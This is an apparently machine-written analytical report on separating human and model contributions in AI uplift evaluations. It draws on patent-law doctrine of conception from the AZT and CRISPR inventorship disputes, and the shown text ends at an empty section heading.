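# Attributing credit between human and model in AI uplift evaluations

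## What an uplift study measures and what it leaves open

An uplift study is an experiment that measures how much better people do at a task with access to an AI model. Researchers let some participants use the model, withhold it from the rest, and compare the results. The difference is the uplift. In *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 practitioners who run such experiments and found that developers and governments increasingly rely on the results when deciding whether and how to release a model.

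An uplift study measures how much better people perform with a model than without it, but the size of that difference is not enough to determine whose ability produced it. People with a model may do well because the model could have done the whole task alone, because they already had most of the skill, or because person and model together could do something neither could do separately. Attribution means distinguishing between these cases, which the usual study design only partly does.

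### Arms, baselines and outcomes

Most uplift studies are randomized controlled trials, the design used to test drugs. Researchers randomly assign participants to work with or without the model. If participants chose for themselves, the AI users might also be more capable or motivated, and the comparison would mix those qualities with the model's effect. Of the 16 studies that the practitioners discussed with Paskov and colleagues, 15 were randomized trials with at least two arms (groups working under different conditions), one with a language model and one without. The median study had 110 participants.

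*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest et al., 2026) reports the results of a hacking trial that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, commissioned from the research organization RAND. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 participants of differing skill attempted security challenges, including three "attack chains", each a complete operation of successive steps. Half of the participants could use AI models such as OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. On the easiest chain, AI access raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among participants with a technical background. Hardly anyone in either group finished the harder chains, and most of the differences between the groups were too small, in a trial of that size, to rule out chance.

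An uplift figure means little unless one knows the baseline, which is what the control arm was allowed to use. Many trials allow ordinary internet search. Others give the control group human experts or different software. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot on AI research work by the evaluation organization METR, gave every participant a model, randomly assigning either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours of active work to reach the level that the others reached in eight. This 1.8-fold speed-up is relative to the older model, and the speed-up over unaided work could be quite different.

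Baselines without AI are becoming hard to maintain. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting evaluations of chemical and biological risk, notes that control participants can get AI help from search engines, which now have it built in, or from commercial chatbots after hours. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026), Becker, Rush and colleagues report that more and more software developers declined to join a METR trial because they did not want to work without AI. Those developers may well be the ones AI helps most, so the researchers think the trial underestimates the speed-up.

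Researchers choose which outcome to score, such as tasks completed, hours spent or marks from a grader. In an Anthropic trial on planning the acquisition of a biological weapon, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan, and the accounting firm Deloitte marked the plans against a detailed rubric. Some researchers report the difference between the two arms' results, and others report the ratio. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026; CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) tabulates earlier trials, and one entry gives ratios of 2.53 for Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 for Claude Sonnet 4. A ratio alone doesn't show the starting level, since a rise from 2 to 5 and a rise from 20 to 50 are both 2.5-fold.

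Organizations also use "uplift" to mean different things. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), the UK institute has reserved the word for help to people with harmful aims, while OpenAI has used it for the improvement of one model version over another. The paper objects that the term presupposes a gain. This is a fair objection, because METR's first trial with experienced open-source developers, which used data from early 2025, found that AI tools slowed them down by 20 percent. In this report, "uplift" means a change in performance in either direction.

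### Why developers and governments want the number

A benchmark, a fixed set of questions that a model answers by itself, shows what the model can produce but not whether a person could turn that output into a weapon or useful software. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) therefore proposes that safety research measure "harmful capability uplift", the change in a user's capacity to cause harm when a model assists. On this view, a model that repeats information available in any library is less worrying than its output might suggest.

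Developers have built the idea of uplift into their rules for releasing models. Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI committed not to deploy a model with "High" capability in a dangerous field until it had sufficiently reduced the associated risks. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* reproduces the biology threshold, which concerned whether a model could meaningfully help novices make known biological or chemical threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. This is effectively an uplift claim, since it specifies a population, an outcome and a baseline. When its models neared that threshold in June 2025, OpenAI announced stronger safeguards, wider testing and extra security controls.

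The practice has spread unevenly. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* listed one trial by Anthropic, the weapon-planning exercise described above, and none by six other large developers. By April 2026 Anthropic's assessment of a single model, Claude Mythos Preview, included two biology uplift trials. Two months later Anthropic judged that that model's successor, Claude Mythos 5, could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors" if run without safeguards. Aguirre and colleagues want regulators to require developers to report the potential uplift from their models.

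### Three scores and three differences

Suppose researchers score the same task under three conditions: people without the model (average score H), the model without people (score M), and people with the model (average score HM). These scores give three differences, and the right-hand column shows their values for an invented case in which H = 20, M = 50 and HM = 60.

| Quantity | Formula | Invented case |
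|---|---|---|
| Uplift | HM − H | 40 |
| Human's added value | HM − M | 10 |
| Synergy | HM − max(H, M) | 10 |

Synergy is the pair's score minus max(H, M), the higher of the two separate scores. It is always the smaller of the uplift and the human's added value. In the invented case, the model scores higher alone, so synergy equals the human's added value. If the person had scored higher alone, synergy would have equaled the uplift.

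An uplift study of this case would measure an uplift of 40 points. Participants who simply handed in the model's own answer would have scored 50, which is 30 points above the unaided score, so their own work added only the other 10. A reader who saw only the total could easily overestimate how much people and model gain by working together.

A trial with only an assisted arm and a human-alone arm cannot show how much the person adds to the model, because it never measures M, the model's score by itself. If H is 20 and HM is 60, the uplift is 40 whatever the value of M. But if M is 5, the person adds 55 points to the model's score, and if M is 70, the person lowers it by 10. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* offers a template sentence for stating a result, with slots for the population, the kind of AI access, the size of the effect, the outcome,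 the comparison condition and the study period. A researcher could fill every slot correctly without reporting M. One of the organizers of a large laboratory trial, writing for METR (2026), acknowledges that such trials measure the combination of a model's maximum capability and the participants' ability to use it.

Adding a model-alone arm is fairly easy for a written test, but researchers still have to write the model's instructions, choose its tools and decide how much computing time is a fair match for the time a person gets. Each of these choices affects M. Tasks with physical steps are harder because a language model without a robot cannot handle a pipette, so M is zero or close to zero however good the model's advice is. The person's added value is then calculated as very large, even if that person only followed the model's advice.

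### What depends on the answer

If M is close to HM, the capability is the model's. Everyone with access then has it, skilled or not, so counting dangerous experts does little to measure the danger. Controls have to apply to the model itself, by limiting who may use it and which requests it fulfills. Developers already do this to some extent. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes two forms of one model. Fable, the form for general use, has additional safeguards that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity.

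If H is close to HM, the capability is the person's, and restricting the model changes little because these people would succeed with a search engine. An ordinary two-arm trial can detect this case, since the uplift is near zero. But uplift is also near zero when both arms fail, as nearly everyone did on the harder attack chains in the RAND trial. That result suggests that neither the participants nor their models were capable enough for the task, which may change with the next model.

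When HM is well above both separate scores, the capability belongs to the pair, and the risk depends on who the users are. An average over one group of participants can then be badly misleading about another. The gap between novices and technical participants on the easiest attack chain (18 points versus 5) is weak evidence of this dependence. An uplift figure for a pair can also go out of date as users learn, even if the model doesn't change. One practitioner interviewed by Paskov and colleagues expected little uplift for a complete novice with AI, but possibly much more for the same person after six months of practice.

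Attribution matters just as much when a trial finds no effect. In a 2025 trial of laboratory work, novices with language models did not succeed significantly more often than novices with the internet alone. Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and colleagues (2026) recount in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* that some observers attributed this to tacit knowledge, the know-how that comes only from hands-on practice, and others to the weakness of the models of the time. A better model would change little if the limit was the novices' lack of practical skill, but if the limit was the models' advice, the result is reassuring only until that advice improves. The overall success rates are compatible with both explanations, so Rodriguez and colleagues went back to the transcripts and found that the models had often given incorrect advice.

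### A distinction from patent law

Together, the three scores measure how much the person and the model each add, but not what kind of contribution each makes. In the invented case, the person's 10 points might come from tidying up the model's answer or from the one idea on which the rest of the answer depends.

Patent law has long separated conception from reduction to practice, because several people often work on one invention and only some of them count as its inventors. Conception is the formation, in the inventor's mind, of a definite and permanent idea of the complete and operative invention. *Stochastic, Dynamic, Fluid Autonomy in Agentic AI* (2025) quotes the courts' description of it as "the complete performance of the mental part of the inventive act". Reduction to practice is the step from idea to working thing. *Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (2026) explains that an inventor can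 take this step either by making the invention and showing that it works or by filing a patent application that describes it fully enough. A technician who builds a device to someone else's complete design has reduced the invention to practice but has not conceived any of it.

The distinction might help in assessing uplift because ideas and execution spread differently. Once a model has written a complete plan, the plan is easy to copy, and anyone with routine training can carry it out. But each new person has to learn laboratory or computer skills for themselves. So a model that supplies the whole idea and leaves only routine work to its users poses a different risk from a model that competently carries out an expert's idea, even if both produce the same uplift. In the second case, the number of people who can come up with the idea limits how far the capability spreads.

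Applying these legal tests to uplift evaluation is this report's own analogy, and a limited search found no published uplift study that uses them. The nearest work is a legal paper, *Inventorship in AI-Assisted Inventions* (Shchetynin, Usta and Khan, 2026). It proposes an experiment in which companies, universities and patent offices would deliberately create test cases to find out how much a human must contribute to an AI-assisted invention to count as its inventor. The paper is about who can be named as inventor on a patent, and most jurisdictions accept only humans. An uplift evaluator doesn't have that restriction and can credit an idea to the model if it came from the model.

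## The AZT patents: who invented a drug that others tested

AZT was once the only drug available against HIV, the virus that causes AIDS. The pharmaceutical company Burroughs Wellcome proposed it as a treatment, and scientists at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) ran the test that first showed it acting on HIV itself. Two generic drug makers later argued in court that the NIH scientists were joint inventors. The 1994 judgment contains the fullest statement of what it takes to conceive an invention, and the same court applied that standard to the CRISPR gene-editing patents in May 2025, according to Foley & Lardner's *Fed Circuit Provides New Guidance on Invention Conception* (2025).

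### Two weeks in February 1985

As Judge Mayer recounted in *Burroughs Wellcome Co. v. Barr Laboratories, Inc.* (1994), Burroughs Wellcome began looking for a treatment soon after scientists identified HIV in mid-1984. It couldn't test compounds on HIV, so it used two related viruses that infect mice. On October 29, Janet Rideout, a company scientist, chose AZT, a known compound, for screening. Her colleague Martha St. Clair found that low concentrations acted strongly against both mouse viruses. On December 5, the five scientists later named on the patents met to discuss patenting AZT as an AIDS treatment.

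Samuel Broder's laboratory at the NIH could test drugs against live HIV in a special line of human immune cells. On February 4, 1985, Burroughs Wellcome sent Broder a sample of AZT under the code name "Compound S". By February 6 the company had a draft British patent application. Broder's colleague Mitsuya tested the compound in mid-February and found it highly active. Broder telephoned the company with the result on February 20. The company filed the British application on March 16 and an American one in September.

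The draft therefore existed two weeks before anyone knew that AZT worked against HIV. The NIH scientists had a strong claim to be inventors if the invention needed the result of February 20, but they came too late if it was already complete on February 6.

A lot of money depended on those two weeks, because each joint inventor, or whoever holds that inventor's rights, may sell the invention independently. When Barr Laboratories applied in 1991 to market generic AZT, the NIH licensed to Barr whatever rights it might have. Pink Sheet's *Barr Labs Granted Nonexclusive AZT License by NIH* reported that the NIH's director, Bernadine Healy, said government scientists had made "vital contributions" and belonged on the patents. Novopharm, another generic manufacturer, argued that leaving the NIH scientists out made the patents invalid. Patients were then paying about $2,200 a year for the drug, according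 to the Los Angeles Times' *Drug Companies Suing for Right to Market Generic AZT*.

After more than three weeks of trial, the judge ruled for Burroughs Wellcome without sending the case to the jury. The Federal Circuit, the court that hears US patent appeals, upheld the ruling on five of the six patents. The Supreme Court declined to review the case (*Generic Drug Companies and NIH Denied AZT Patent Appeal*, Antiviral Agents Bulletin, 1996).

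### What an inventor must have in mind

Conception requires a "definite and permanent" idea, which Mayer explained as "a specific, settled idea, a particular solution to the problem at hand". A general goal or a research plan is not enough, and the idea has to cover every feature the patent claims. Burroughs Wellcome had started with only the goal of treating AIDS, but by February 6 its scientists had chosen a compound and worked out how to turn it into a medicine and give it to patients.

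In a later case, an apparently similar idea did not count as an invention. At a 1997 World Health Organization meeting, the eye specialist Chandler Dawson proposed treating a blinding infection by applying azithromycin, an antibiotic that doctors already gave by mouth, directly to the eye. He listed several substances that might carry the drug, but the meeting's documents noted that someone still had to determine its efficacy and dosing. Bryson (2013), in *Dawson v. Dawson & Bowman*, upheld the patent office's finding that this was a plan for research, which became an invention only after Lyle Bowman, who worked at a company developing eye medicines, joined the project. A dissenting judge thought Dawson had said enough, since he had mentioned both the eventual carrier and, as a model, a 0.5 percent ointment of a different antibiotic. The ruling doesn't fix exactly how much detail an inventor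 needs, because the court was reviewing the patent office's findings deferentially and had no testimony from Dawson. But both cases concerned a new use for a known drug, and Burroughs Wellcome had written down the doses, which Dawson's proposal left open.

The idea must also be clear enough that someone with ordinary skill in the field could carry it out without extensive research or experimentation. In the first *Burroughs Wellcome Co. v. Barr Laboratories, Inc.* ruling (1993), trial judge Howard treated this as the objective half of the test and the inventor's state of mind as the subjective half. Four expert witnesses, including one Barr had designated, agreed that a person of ordinary skill could learn from the draft application how to treat HIV patients with AZT. The draft's dosage ranges covered those the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommended in 1987.

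Most of the lawsuit was about the rule that an inventor does not have to know the invention will work. Barr and Novopharm argued that in a field as unpredictable as drug research, an inventor with no reasonable expectation of success has only a hope. They wanted to show the jury evidence that mouse viruses were a poor guide to HIV, but Howard excluded it. Mayer agreed that it was irrelevant, because finding out that an invention works is part of reducing it to practice. Bryson later wrote more exactly that an inventor must know how to make the idea operative, which is different from knowing that the finished invention will work.

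The rule has a long history. When the case reached the Supreme Court, the government's lawyers sided with Burroughs Wellcome, even though the NIH had licensed Barr. Days, Hunger and colleagues point out in their *Brief for the United States as Amicus Curiae* that Alexander Graham Bell had not yet transmitted intelligible speech when he applied to patent the telephone, and that the Supreme Court upheld the patent anyway in 1888.

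A patent dispute over sea lampreys, a parasite that was destroying fish in the Great Lakes, gave a practical reason for the rule. A German chemical company suggested a compound to a US government agency, which tested it and found that it killed lamprey larvae. Both applied for a patent, and Rich (1964), in *Applegate and Howell v. Scherer, Frensch and Stahler*, decided for the company. If conception required knowing that the compound worked, nobody could safely send an idea to someone else for testing, because a tester who used only ordinary skill would get the credit.

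Barr objected that companies could now pair many compounds with many diseases and claim to have invented whichever treatments worked. Days and colleagues replied that a bare list would not enable a skilled person to carry out the invention, and that conception alone is not enough for a patent. They also thought Barr's alternative was unworkable, because inventors routinely write down their ideas but seldom record how confident they are in them. This reply does not fully answer Barr's objection. In an antiperspirant case that their own brief cites, a scientist chose 69 compounds for another company to test, and one proved highly effective. The scientist was held to be the sole inventor despite not having known that this compound was better than the other 68.

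Finally, conception must be corroborated. Because it happens in the mind, courts do not take the inventor's word for it and look for other evidence, preferably a record made at the time. Here, that record was the draft application. Mayer treated it as evidence that the scientists had already formed the idea, not as the conception itself. He did not know exactly when they had formed it, but the draft showed that it was no later than February 6, which was early enough to decide the case.

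### More than a pair of hands

Howard had dismissed Broder and Mitsuya as a "pair of hands", technicians who tested what the company sent them in the way it directed. Mayer rejected that description. The company had suggested initial concentrations, but the NIH scientists controlled the testing, used a cell line they had patented, and interpreted results that very few others were qualified to interpret.

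The scientists were still not inventors on the five patents for AZT as a treatment, because their work did not change the idea. Their tests were brief and confirmed what the company had already written in its draft. The clinical trials that followed were a normal step in bringing any drug to market. Mayer wrote that a long period of failed experiments and modifications might have shown that the original idea was incomplete, a possibility that became central to the CRISPR dispute. He also stressed that experimental work can make someone a joint inventor if it helps the collaborators arrive at the definite idea.

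The finding that conception was complete seems to contradict the finding that the next step took rare expertise, because conception is complete only when ordinary skill is enough to finish the job. Rich's argument about the lamprey compound had assumed a tester of ordinary skill, and Novopharm told the Supreme Court that scientists who were more than a pair of hands had to be joint inventors. Days and colleagues answered that the testers' skill might have mattered if the idea had still been unfinished, but became irrelevant once it was complete. The best way to reconcile the two findings is to separate the tasks. Finding out in a laboratory whether AZT acted on HIV took unusual skill, but the invention was preparing the capsules and giving them to a patient as the draft described, which took only ordinary skill.

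The Federal Circuit held again in 2009, in *University of Pittsburgh v. Hedrick*, that a collaborator does not become an inventor by proving that an idea works, even in chemistry and biology (Genetic Engineering & Biotechnology News, 2009).

### The sixth patent

HIV destroys T-cells, white blood cells that the immune system depends on. The sixth patent claimed a method of using AZT to raise an infected person's T-cell count. Broder and another NIH scientist, Robert Yarchoan, had run the first study in patients, and on July 23, 1985, Broder told the company that T-cell counts could rise during treatment. Novopharm argued that the company's scientists had not thought of this before Broder told them.

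Howard had considered the increase an obvious consequence of stopping the virus. Mayer replied that the test was whether these particular inventors actually had the idea, not whether it would have been obvious to another skilled person.

The evidence was mixed. The draft application stated that HIV destroys T-cells and that AZT treats the infection, and the plan for the patient study called for doctors to monitor T-cell counts. This could suggest that the company expected the counts to recover, but nobody had written that down. An earlier drug, suramin, had shown some activity against HIV but apparently had not restored T-cells, so scientists might have expected AZT only to stop further losses. Novopharm also contended that the NIH had helped write the study plan, which would make it poor evidence of what the company's scientists had thought of on their own. A judge who decides a case without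 the jury must draw every reasonable inference against the side that asked for the ruling, so Mayer sent the sixth patent back to the trial court.

All six patents came from one original application and named the same five people, but Mayer treated each as a different invention because each claimed something different. One claimed a capsule containing 5 to 500 milligrams of AZT, another claimed treating AIDS with AZT taken by mouth, and the sixth claimed increasing T-cells. The company's scientists could therefore be the sole inventors of the treatment without being the sole inventors of every effect claimed for it. A court assigns credit claim by claim, so it must establish exactly what a claim covers before asking who had that idea and when.

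In a partial dissent in the same case, Judge Lourie objected to dividing the work so finely. Apparently nobody could treat an HIV patient with AZT without also raising the T-cell count, so Lourie thought the sixth patent merely described the same treatment by one of its effects. He compared the majority's approach to calling the use of aspirin for pain one invention and the mechanism by which it relieves pain another. If the NIH scientists became joint inventors of the sixth patent alone, companies with an NIH license might be free to use AZT under that patent while infringing the others. The majority answered that neither side had asked the court to decide whether the patents covered the same invention, so it had to assume that they did not. Lourie's objection still applies to claim-by-claim credit as a method, which is only as sensible as the division into claims.

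Lourie also thought it inconsistent to hold that an inventor need not expect success and then consider whether scientists expected T-cells to recover. But Mayer's use of the evidence is defensible, because if experts in the field had no reason to expect a recovery, the company's scientists are less likely to have thought of one.

Their other disagreement was about what later experiments can prove. Mayer had written that a successful reduction to practice can be the best corroboration of an idea, and that later failures can show an idea was incomplete. Lourie thought this was confused, because corroboration is independent evidence that someone had an idea on a certain date, and a successful experiment in April does not show what anyone was thinking in January. He also argued that an idea that turns out not to work was still an idea. Lourie was right about dates, and in the AZT case the draft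 of February 6 established the date. But later work can still be evidence of how specific an idea was, if the people doing that work had to fill in large parts of the idea themselves.

### When the idea arrives only with the result

Sometimes nobody has a complete idea until the experiment succeeds, so conception and reduction to practice happen together. *The Doctrine of Simultaneous Conception and Reduction to Practice* (Asher, 2003) traces this principle to Robinson's 1890 legal treatise. Robinson had in mind inventors who guess that a substance might serve some purpose, then try it and find that it does.

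Barr and Novopharm relied on a case of this kind about an insecticide. Two chemists, Smith in the government and Euclid Bousquet at du Pont, had separately suggested that phenthiazine, a known compound, might kill insects. Bousquet made the suggestion in 1930, but his test on flies failed the next year, partly because the compound would barely dissolve in kerosene. Hatfield (1940), in *Smith v. Bousquet*, found that neither man had known which insects the compound might kill or how to apply it until a test succeeded. Du Pont's laboratory tests on moth larvae in 1933 did not help Bousquet either, because they did not show whether the compound would work outdoors without damaging the plants. Smith won because he had filed his patent application first, in June 1934.

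The generic manufacturers took the case to mean that in unpredictable sciences there is no conception before a successful test. Mayer read it more narrowly. In his reading, the two chemists had failed to show an earlier conception because their ideas were vague, and the unpredictability of chemistry alone would not have led to that result. This narrows the older decision somewhat, since Hatfield had quoted with approval a patent examiner who put considerable weight on unpredictability. But it explains why the AZT case was decided differently, because Burroughs Wellcome had named the disease, the drug and the dose before the test.

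The dispute over the human gene for erythropoietin, a protein that stimulates the production of red blood cells, is a clearer example. Several companies were trying to isolate the gene in the early 1980s, and in 1981 Fritsch, a scientist at Genetics Institute, thought of searching for it with two sets of short DNA probes. Fu-Kuen Lin at Amgen isolated the gene in September 1983, and Fritsch did so in May 1984. Genetics Institute claimed that Fritsch was the first inventor because the strategy was his. In *Amgen, Inc. v. Chugai Pharmaceutical Co., Ltd*, Lourie (1991) disagreed, because the patent claimed the isolated DNA sequence and neither scientist could say what that sequence was before isolating the gene. Until then, Fritsch had a goal and a possible method, which other companies had tried without success.

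Lourie went further in *Fiers v. Revel* (1993), holding that even a workable, routine method of finding a gene is not conception of the gene. Otherwise people could patent research plans. The inventor does not need a perfect description, though. The law firm Fish & Richardson reports that, in a 2013 case, Pfizer's scientists had conceived a DNA segment once they had isolated it and recognized its useful properties, although they had misidentified 8 of its 1,143 building blocks. AZT raised no such difficulty, because chemists already knew its structure and how to make it.

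Asher wants courts to abandon the doctrine, arguing that it has no basis in the patent statute and favors large companies, which can afford laboratories, over small inventors who have only the idea. The complaint about cost is fair, but for genes the result follows from what the inventor chose to claim. An inventor can conceive a method of searching for a gene before finding the gene, but cannot yet have conceived the gene itself.

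When a model in an uplift study supplies a complete plan and people do only routine work to carry it out, the model's role is like Burroughs Wellcome's, and the idea is the model's. If the model only checks or carries out a person's complete plan, its role is like the NIH's, and the idea remains the person's, however capable the model is. A model that suggests a promising approach but leaves the person to discover the quantities or the method has made a contribution closer to Fritsch's strategy or Dawson's proposal. To tell these cases apart, an evaluator needs a copy of the plan from before anyone tried it and must judge each result of interest separately. The analogy is weaker for rare skill. Patent law could disregard the NIH scientists' expertise once the idea was complete, but an evaluator of dangerous capabilities must take such expertise into account, because the need for it limits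 how many people could use a plan.

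## The CRISPR dispute: does a struggle to make it work mean the idea was incomplete

In the AZT case, Burroughs Wellcome wrote down its idea and the first test on HIV confirmed it two weeks later. The dispute over CRISPR gene editing is harder to judge. A team led by the University of California sketched a gene-editing system in March 2012, then spent months failing to make it work in animal cells while other laboratories succeeded. The team may have had a complete idea in March and struggled only to carry it out, or it may have struggled because the idea was missing something.

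CRISPR is an immune defense that bacteria use to cut DNA. In the version at issue, two strands of RNA, a chemical relative of DNA, guide a protein called Cas9 to the place where it cuts. Cas9 can be aimed at a new target by changing only the RNA sequence, while older editing tools needed a newly designed protein each time. The California team simplified the system by joining the two strands into a "single guide", and showed that it could cut DNA in a test tube. The disputed patents cover the system's use in eukaryotic cells, the cells with a nucleus that make up animals and plants.

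The California side consists of the University of California, the University of Vienna and Emmanuelle Charpentier, who shared the 2020 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with California's Jennifer Doudna. The other side is the Broad Institute, where Feng Zhang led the work, MIT and Harvard. Both sides applied for patents when US law still awarded them to whoever invented first. Under that rule, the first side to reduce the invention to practice wins unless the other proves that it conceived the invention earlier and then worked on it diligently. The Patent Trial and Appeal Board, a tribunal in the US patent office, found that Broad had reduced the invention to practice by October 5, 2012, when Zhang submitted a paper to *Science*. California did so later that month, so it had to prove an earlier conception.

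### From March to October 2012

The Federal Circuit's *Regents of the University of California v. Broad Institute, Inc.* (2025) describes what each side did. On March 1, Martin Jinek, one of the California scientists, wrote in a notebook a description of the system and experiments to test it in mammalian cells. On April 11, he sent Doudna a form listing two ways to get the system into cells: injecting it, or giving the cells DNA from which they would make its parts. By May 28, he had a specific plan for human cells.

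The team presented the single guide at a Berkeley conference in June and published it in *Science* soon afterwards. Zhang learned of the guide on June 26 from the researcher Luciano Marraffini and immediately planned tests. By his account, he edited DNA in mouse cells on July 20 and repeated the result by the end of the month. His laboratory was one of five outside the California team that reported success between July and December.

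The California team's own experiments went badly. In one August test by a collaborator, Florian Raible, about one in 30 injected zebrafish embryos had no eyes, the expected sign of editing. The team suspected the defect had another cause, and Raible stopped in September. In human cells, a test on August 9 gave what Doudna called "very exciting" evidence, but the follow-up experiments showed nothing. On October 11 she described the latest results as "disappointing", and she and Jinek discussed redesigning the guide RNA. A graduate student reported evidence of editing on October 29.

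### Doubt and change

In February 2022 the board ruled for Broad, mainly because of these failures and the scientists' worried emails. The Federal Circuit set aside that ruling on May 12, 2025. Judge Reyna wrote that the board, contrary to the AZT ruling, had merged conception with reduction to practice by requiring the scientists to know their system would work.

The board had also treated doubt as evidence that the idea was incomplete. Reyna returned to a distinction from the AZT case, between the general uncertainty of experimental science and failures that show the idea itself was not specific enough. An anxious email could reflect either. A scientist may despair of an experiment and then repeat it unchanged, with the same idea, so the board should have asked whether the scientists' doubts led to modifications that "substantively changed their original idea".

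Finally, the board had refused to consider whether people of ordinary skill could have made the system work, and had dismissed the other laboratories as "competing inventors". Reyna held that other people's successes with routine methods are relevant, as are their failures. The board also had to ask whether the California scientists had described routine methods in the spring and used them when they succeeded. The amount of testing is a poor guide to whether the idea was complete, because many experiments may require only routine skill.

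The board had relied on *Hitzeman v. Rutter*, a 2001 decision that limits how vague an idea can be and still count as a conception. Hitzeman had claimed yeast that would make a viral protein and assemble it into particles, which yeast had never done before. The court called this a "bare hope". An inventor with a research plan has not yet conceived the invention if it will take extensive research before they can reasonably expect to achieve what the patent claims. Reyna thought the CRISPR case was different, because Hitzeman had claimed the result of a biological process and the CRISPR patents claimed a system that functions in eukaryotic cells. To show conception, the California scientists needed more than a general hope that their system would work, but they did not need to be certain.

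Reyna sent the question of who had conceived the invention first back to the board. But the court upheld the board's finding that California's patent applications of May and October 2012 did not show possession of the invention. The field was "highly unpredictable", and the applications did not give specific instructions for eukaryotic cells or indicate that none were needed.

### The board rules for Broad again

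On March 26, 2026, the Patent Trial and Appeal Board reached the same result in its *Decision on Priority*. Judge Katz considered the other laboratories' successes but found that they had more than ordinary skill. The person of ordinary skill was a practicing PhD scientist who knew the routine techniques but was less capable than the laboratories of Zhang, George Church, Jin-Soo Kim and Keith Joung.

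Katz based this on California's own witnesses. Marraffini had called the next step "just a matter of trying it", but added that Zhang had the expertise to make it work. Erik Sontheimer testified that the work required only routine techniques, though laboratories that already edited genes could start faster. He attributed their advantage to equipment, materials and experienced staff, and denied that they had unique knowledge.

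Katz also doubted that the successes were independent or routine. Church and Joung had close ties to Zhang, and the other two laboratories, Kim's and Chen's, were connected to companies that claimed the same invention. California argued that all four laboratories had reused methods from older editing tools, but their publications did not support this. Church and Joung had used a longer guide RNA than the one in California's test-tube experiments. California answered that the extra sequence came from the natural RNA in its own June paper, and that Kim had succeeded without it. Katz accepted that there may have been several ways to succeed, but still thought some change to California's design had probably been necessary.

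Skilled people had also failed. Raible was experienced in editing zebrafish genes, and Meyer, another collaborator, was an expert on the worm *C. elegans* but got no mutants in the summer of 2012. She and Doudna reported success only in July 2013, after trying a two-strand guide like one that Broad had used.

Katz again relied on the emails, this time as evidence that California had changed its approach during its own experiments. On October 24, after Broad had already succeeded, Doudna wrote "we know the problem is with the RNA" and suggested preparing other versions of Cas9. The team had tried several designs over seven months, which Katz thought inconsistent with a complete idea. California blamed the failures on "bad luck, bad hands, or poor detection", since graduate students had performed the experiments. Katz replied that the inventors had directed the students and recommended significant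 changes instead of simply telling them to keep trying.

California's best argument is that the October success used the guide RNA component it had built by May 28. It says the Cas9 component differed only in codon optimization (rewriting a gene so that cells produce the protein more efficiently), which the team had also considered in May. If this is right, the scientists tried alternatives and then succeeded with the original plan. Katz acknowledged that they had used the May guide throughout, but gave more weight to the other versions they tried alongside it. Those versions are reasonable evidence that the scientists had not settled on one solution, but weaker evidence that the May plan lacked anything. The decision doesn't clearly identify a missing part that the final experiment needed.

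The board also rejected California's claim that Zhang had derived the invention from what Marraffini told him, because the California scientists could not have passed on a complete idea before they had one.

In *The Decision on Priority*, Noonan (2026) objects that the board disqualified the successful laboratories for being too skilled and overlooked Broad's earlier failures. California's brief quotes Zhang's team describing experiments that "all failed" before June 26. Every laboratory that succeeded used a single guide, which none had recognized before California disclosed it. Even Broad's priority motion claimed conception no earlier than June 26, the day Zhang heard from Marraffini, according to an order of the Patent Trial and Appeal Board (2026).

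Zhang had worked on CRISPR since 2011 and succeeded within about a month of learning of the single guide, which is good evidence that California's idea made a large difference. His success can't show whether the idea was complete, because his laboratory may have filled any gaps from its own experience. An uplift study that finds experts do much better with a model's plan has the same limitation.

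Noonan's point about skill is harder to answer. If success counts as a sign of extraordinary skill, other people's success can never show that an idea was complete. Katz did have testimony that these laboratories were unusually well prepared. But the board had earlier defined ordinary skill simply as that of a practicing PhD scientist, and Katz added the comparison with the successful laboratories after it was known who had succeeded.

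The California side appealed again in May 2026, as Tesfaye reports in *PTAB Reaffirms Broad's Priority in CRISPR-Cas9 Interference*, and the case is still open. The law firm WSGR expects the appeal to be difficult because the board has now explained how it applied the correct standard and the Federal Circuit usually defers to the board's factual findings.

### Does the 2025 opinion contradict itself?

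In *A "Bare Hope of A Result"*, the law professor Jacob Sherkow (2025) argues that a struggle to make an idea work does mean the idea was incomplete. The court called gene editing in eukaryotic cells highly unpredictable, yet told the board to consider whether routine skill was enough to achieve it. If the technique turned out to be easy, that was a "miracle of biology" and is not evidence of what researchers expected in 2012.

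The two statements can both be true, because a procedure can be routine even when its outcome is uncertain, as it was with AZT. Reyna also found only that the board had to consider the evidence, not that routine skill was enough. But the tension Sherkow noticed mattered on remand, when Katz used the court's remarks about unpredictability to support the finding that a person of ordinary skill would have needed more instruction than California gave.

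Sherkow's second criticism is that conception happens in the inventor's mind, so another laboratory's success can't show what Jinek was thinking in March. That is true of the inventor's state of mind, but the test also has an objective part, and other people's attempts are about the most direct evidence for it. The notebook and the April form are needed to show that the idea was Jinek's. These are different things to prove, as Sherkow says, and the court could have separated them better.

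He also calls the distinction between a "result" and a "function" nonsense, and it is hard to defend, since one could equally well describe an edited gene as the result of putting Cas9 into a cell or as the function of the system. The more useful part of *Hitzeman* is the question of whether a skilled person could reasonably have predicted that the planned experiments would produce what the patent claimed.

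Sherkow's last objection concerns a 2018 ruling in which the same court upheld a finding that researchers had no reasonable expectation of success in eukaryotic cells. That finding is why Broad's claims counted as a separate invention from California's broader ones. Sherkow finds the ruling hard to reconcile with the possibility that California had already conceived the invention. Part of the answer is that the 2018 case was about obviousness, where expected success matters more than it does for conception. But under *Hitzeman*, reasonable expectation of success also matters for conception when a plan still needs extensive research. The answer therefore works only if California's plan did not need such research, and Katz found that it did.

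### When participants fail with a model's plan

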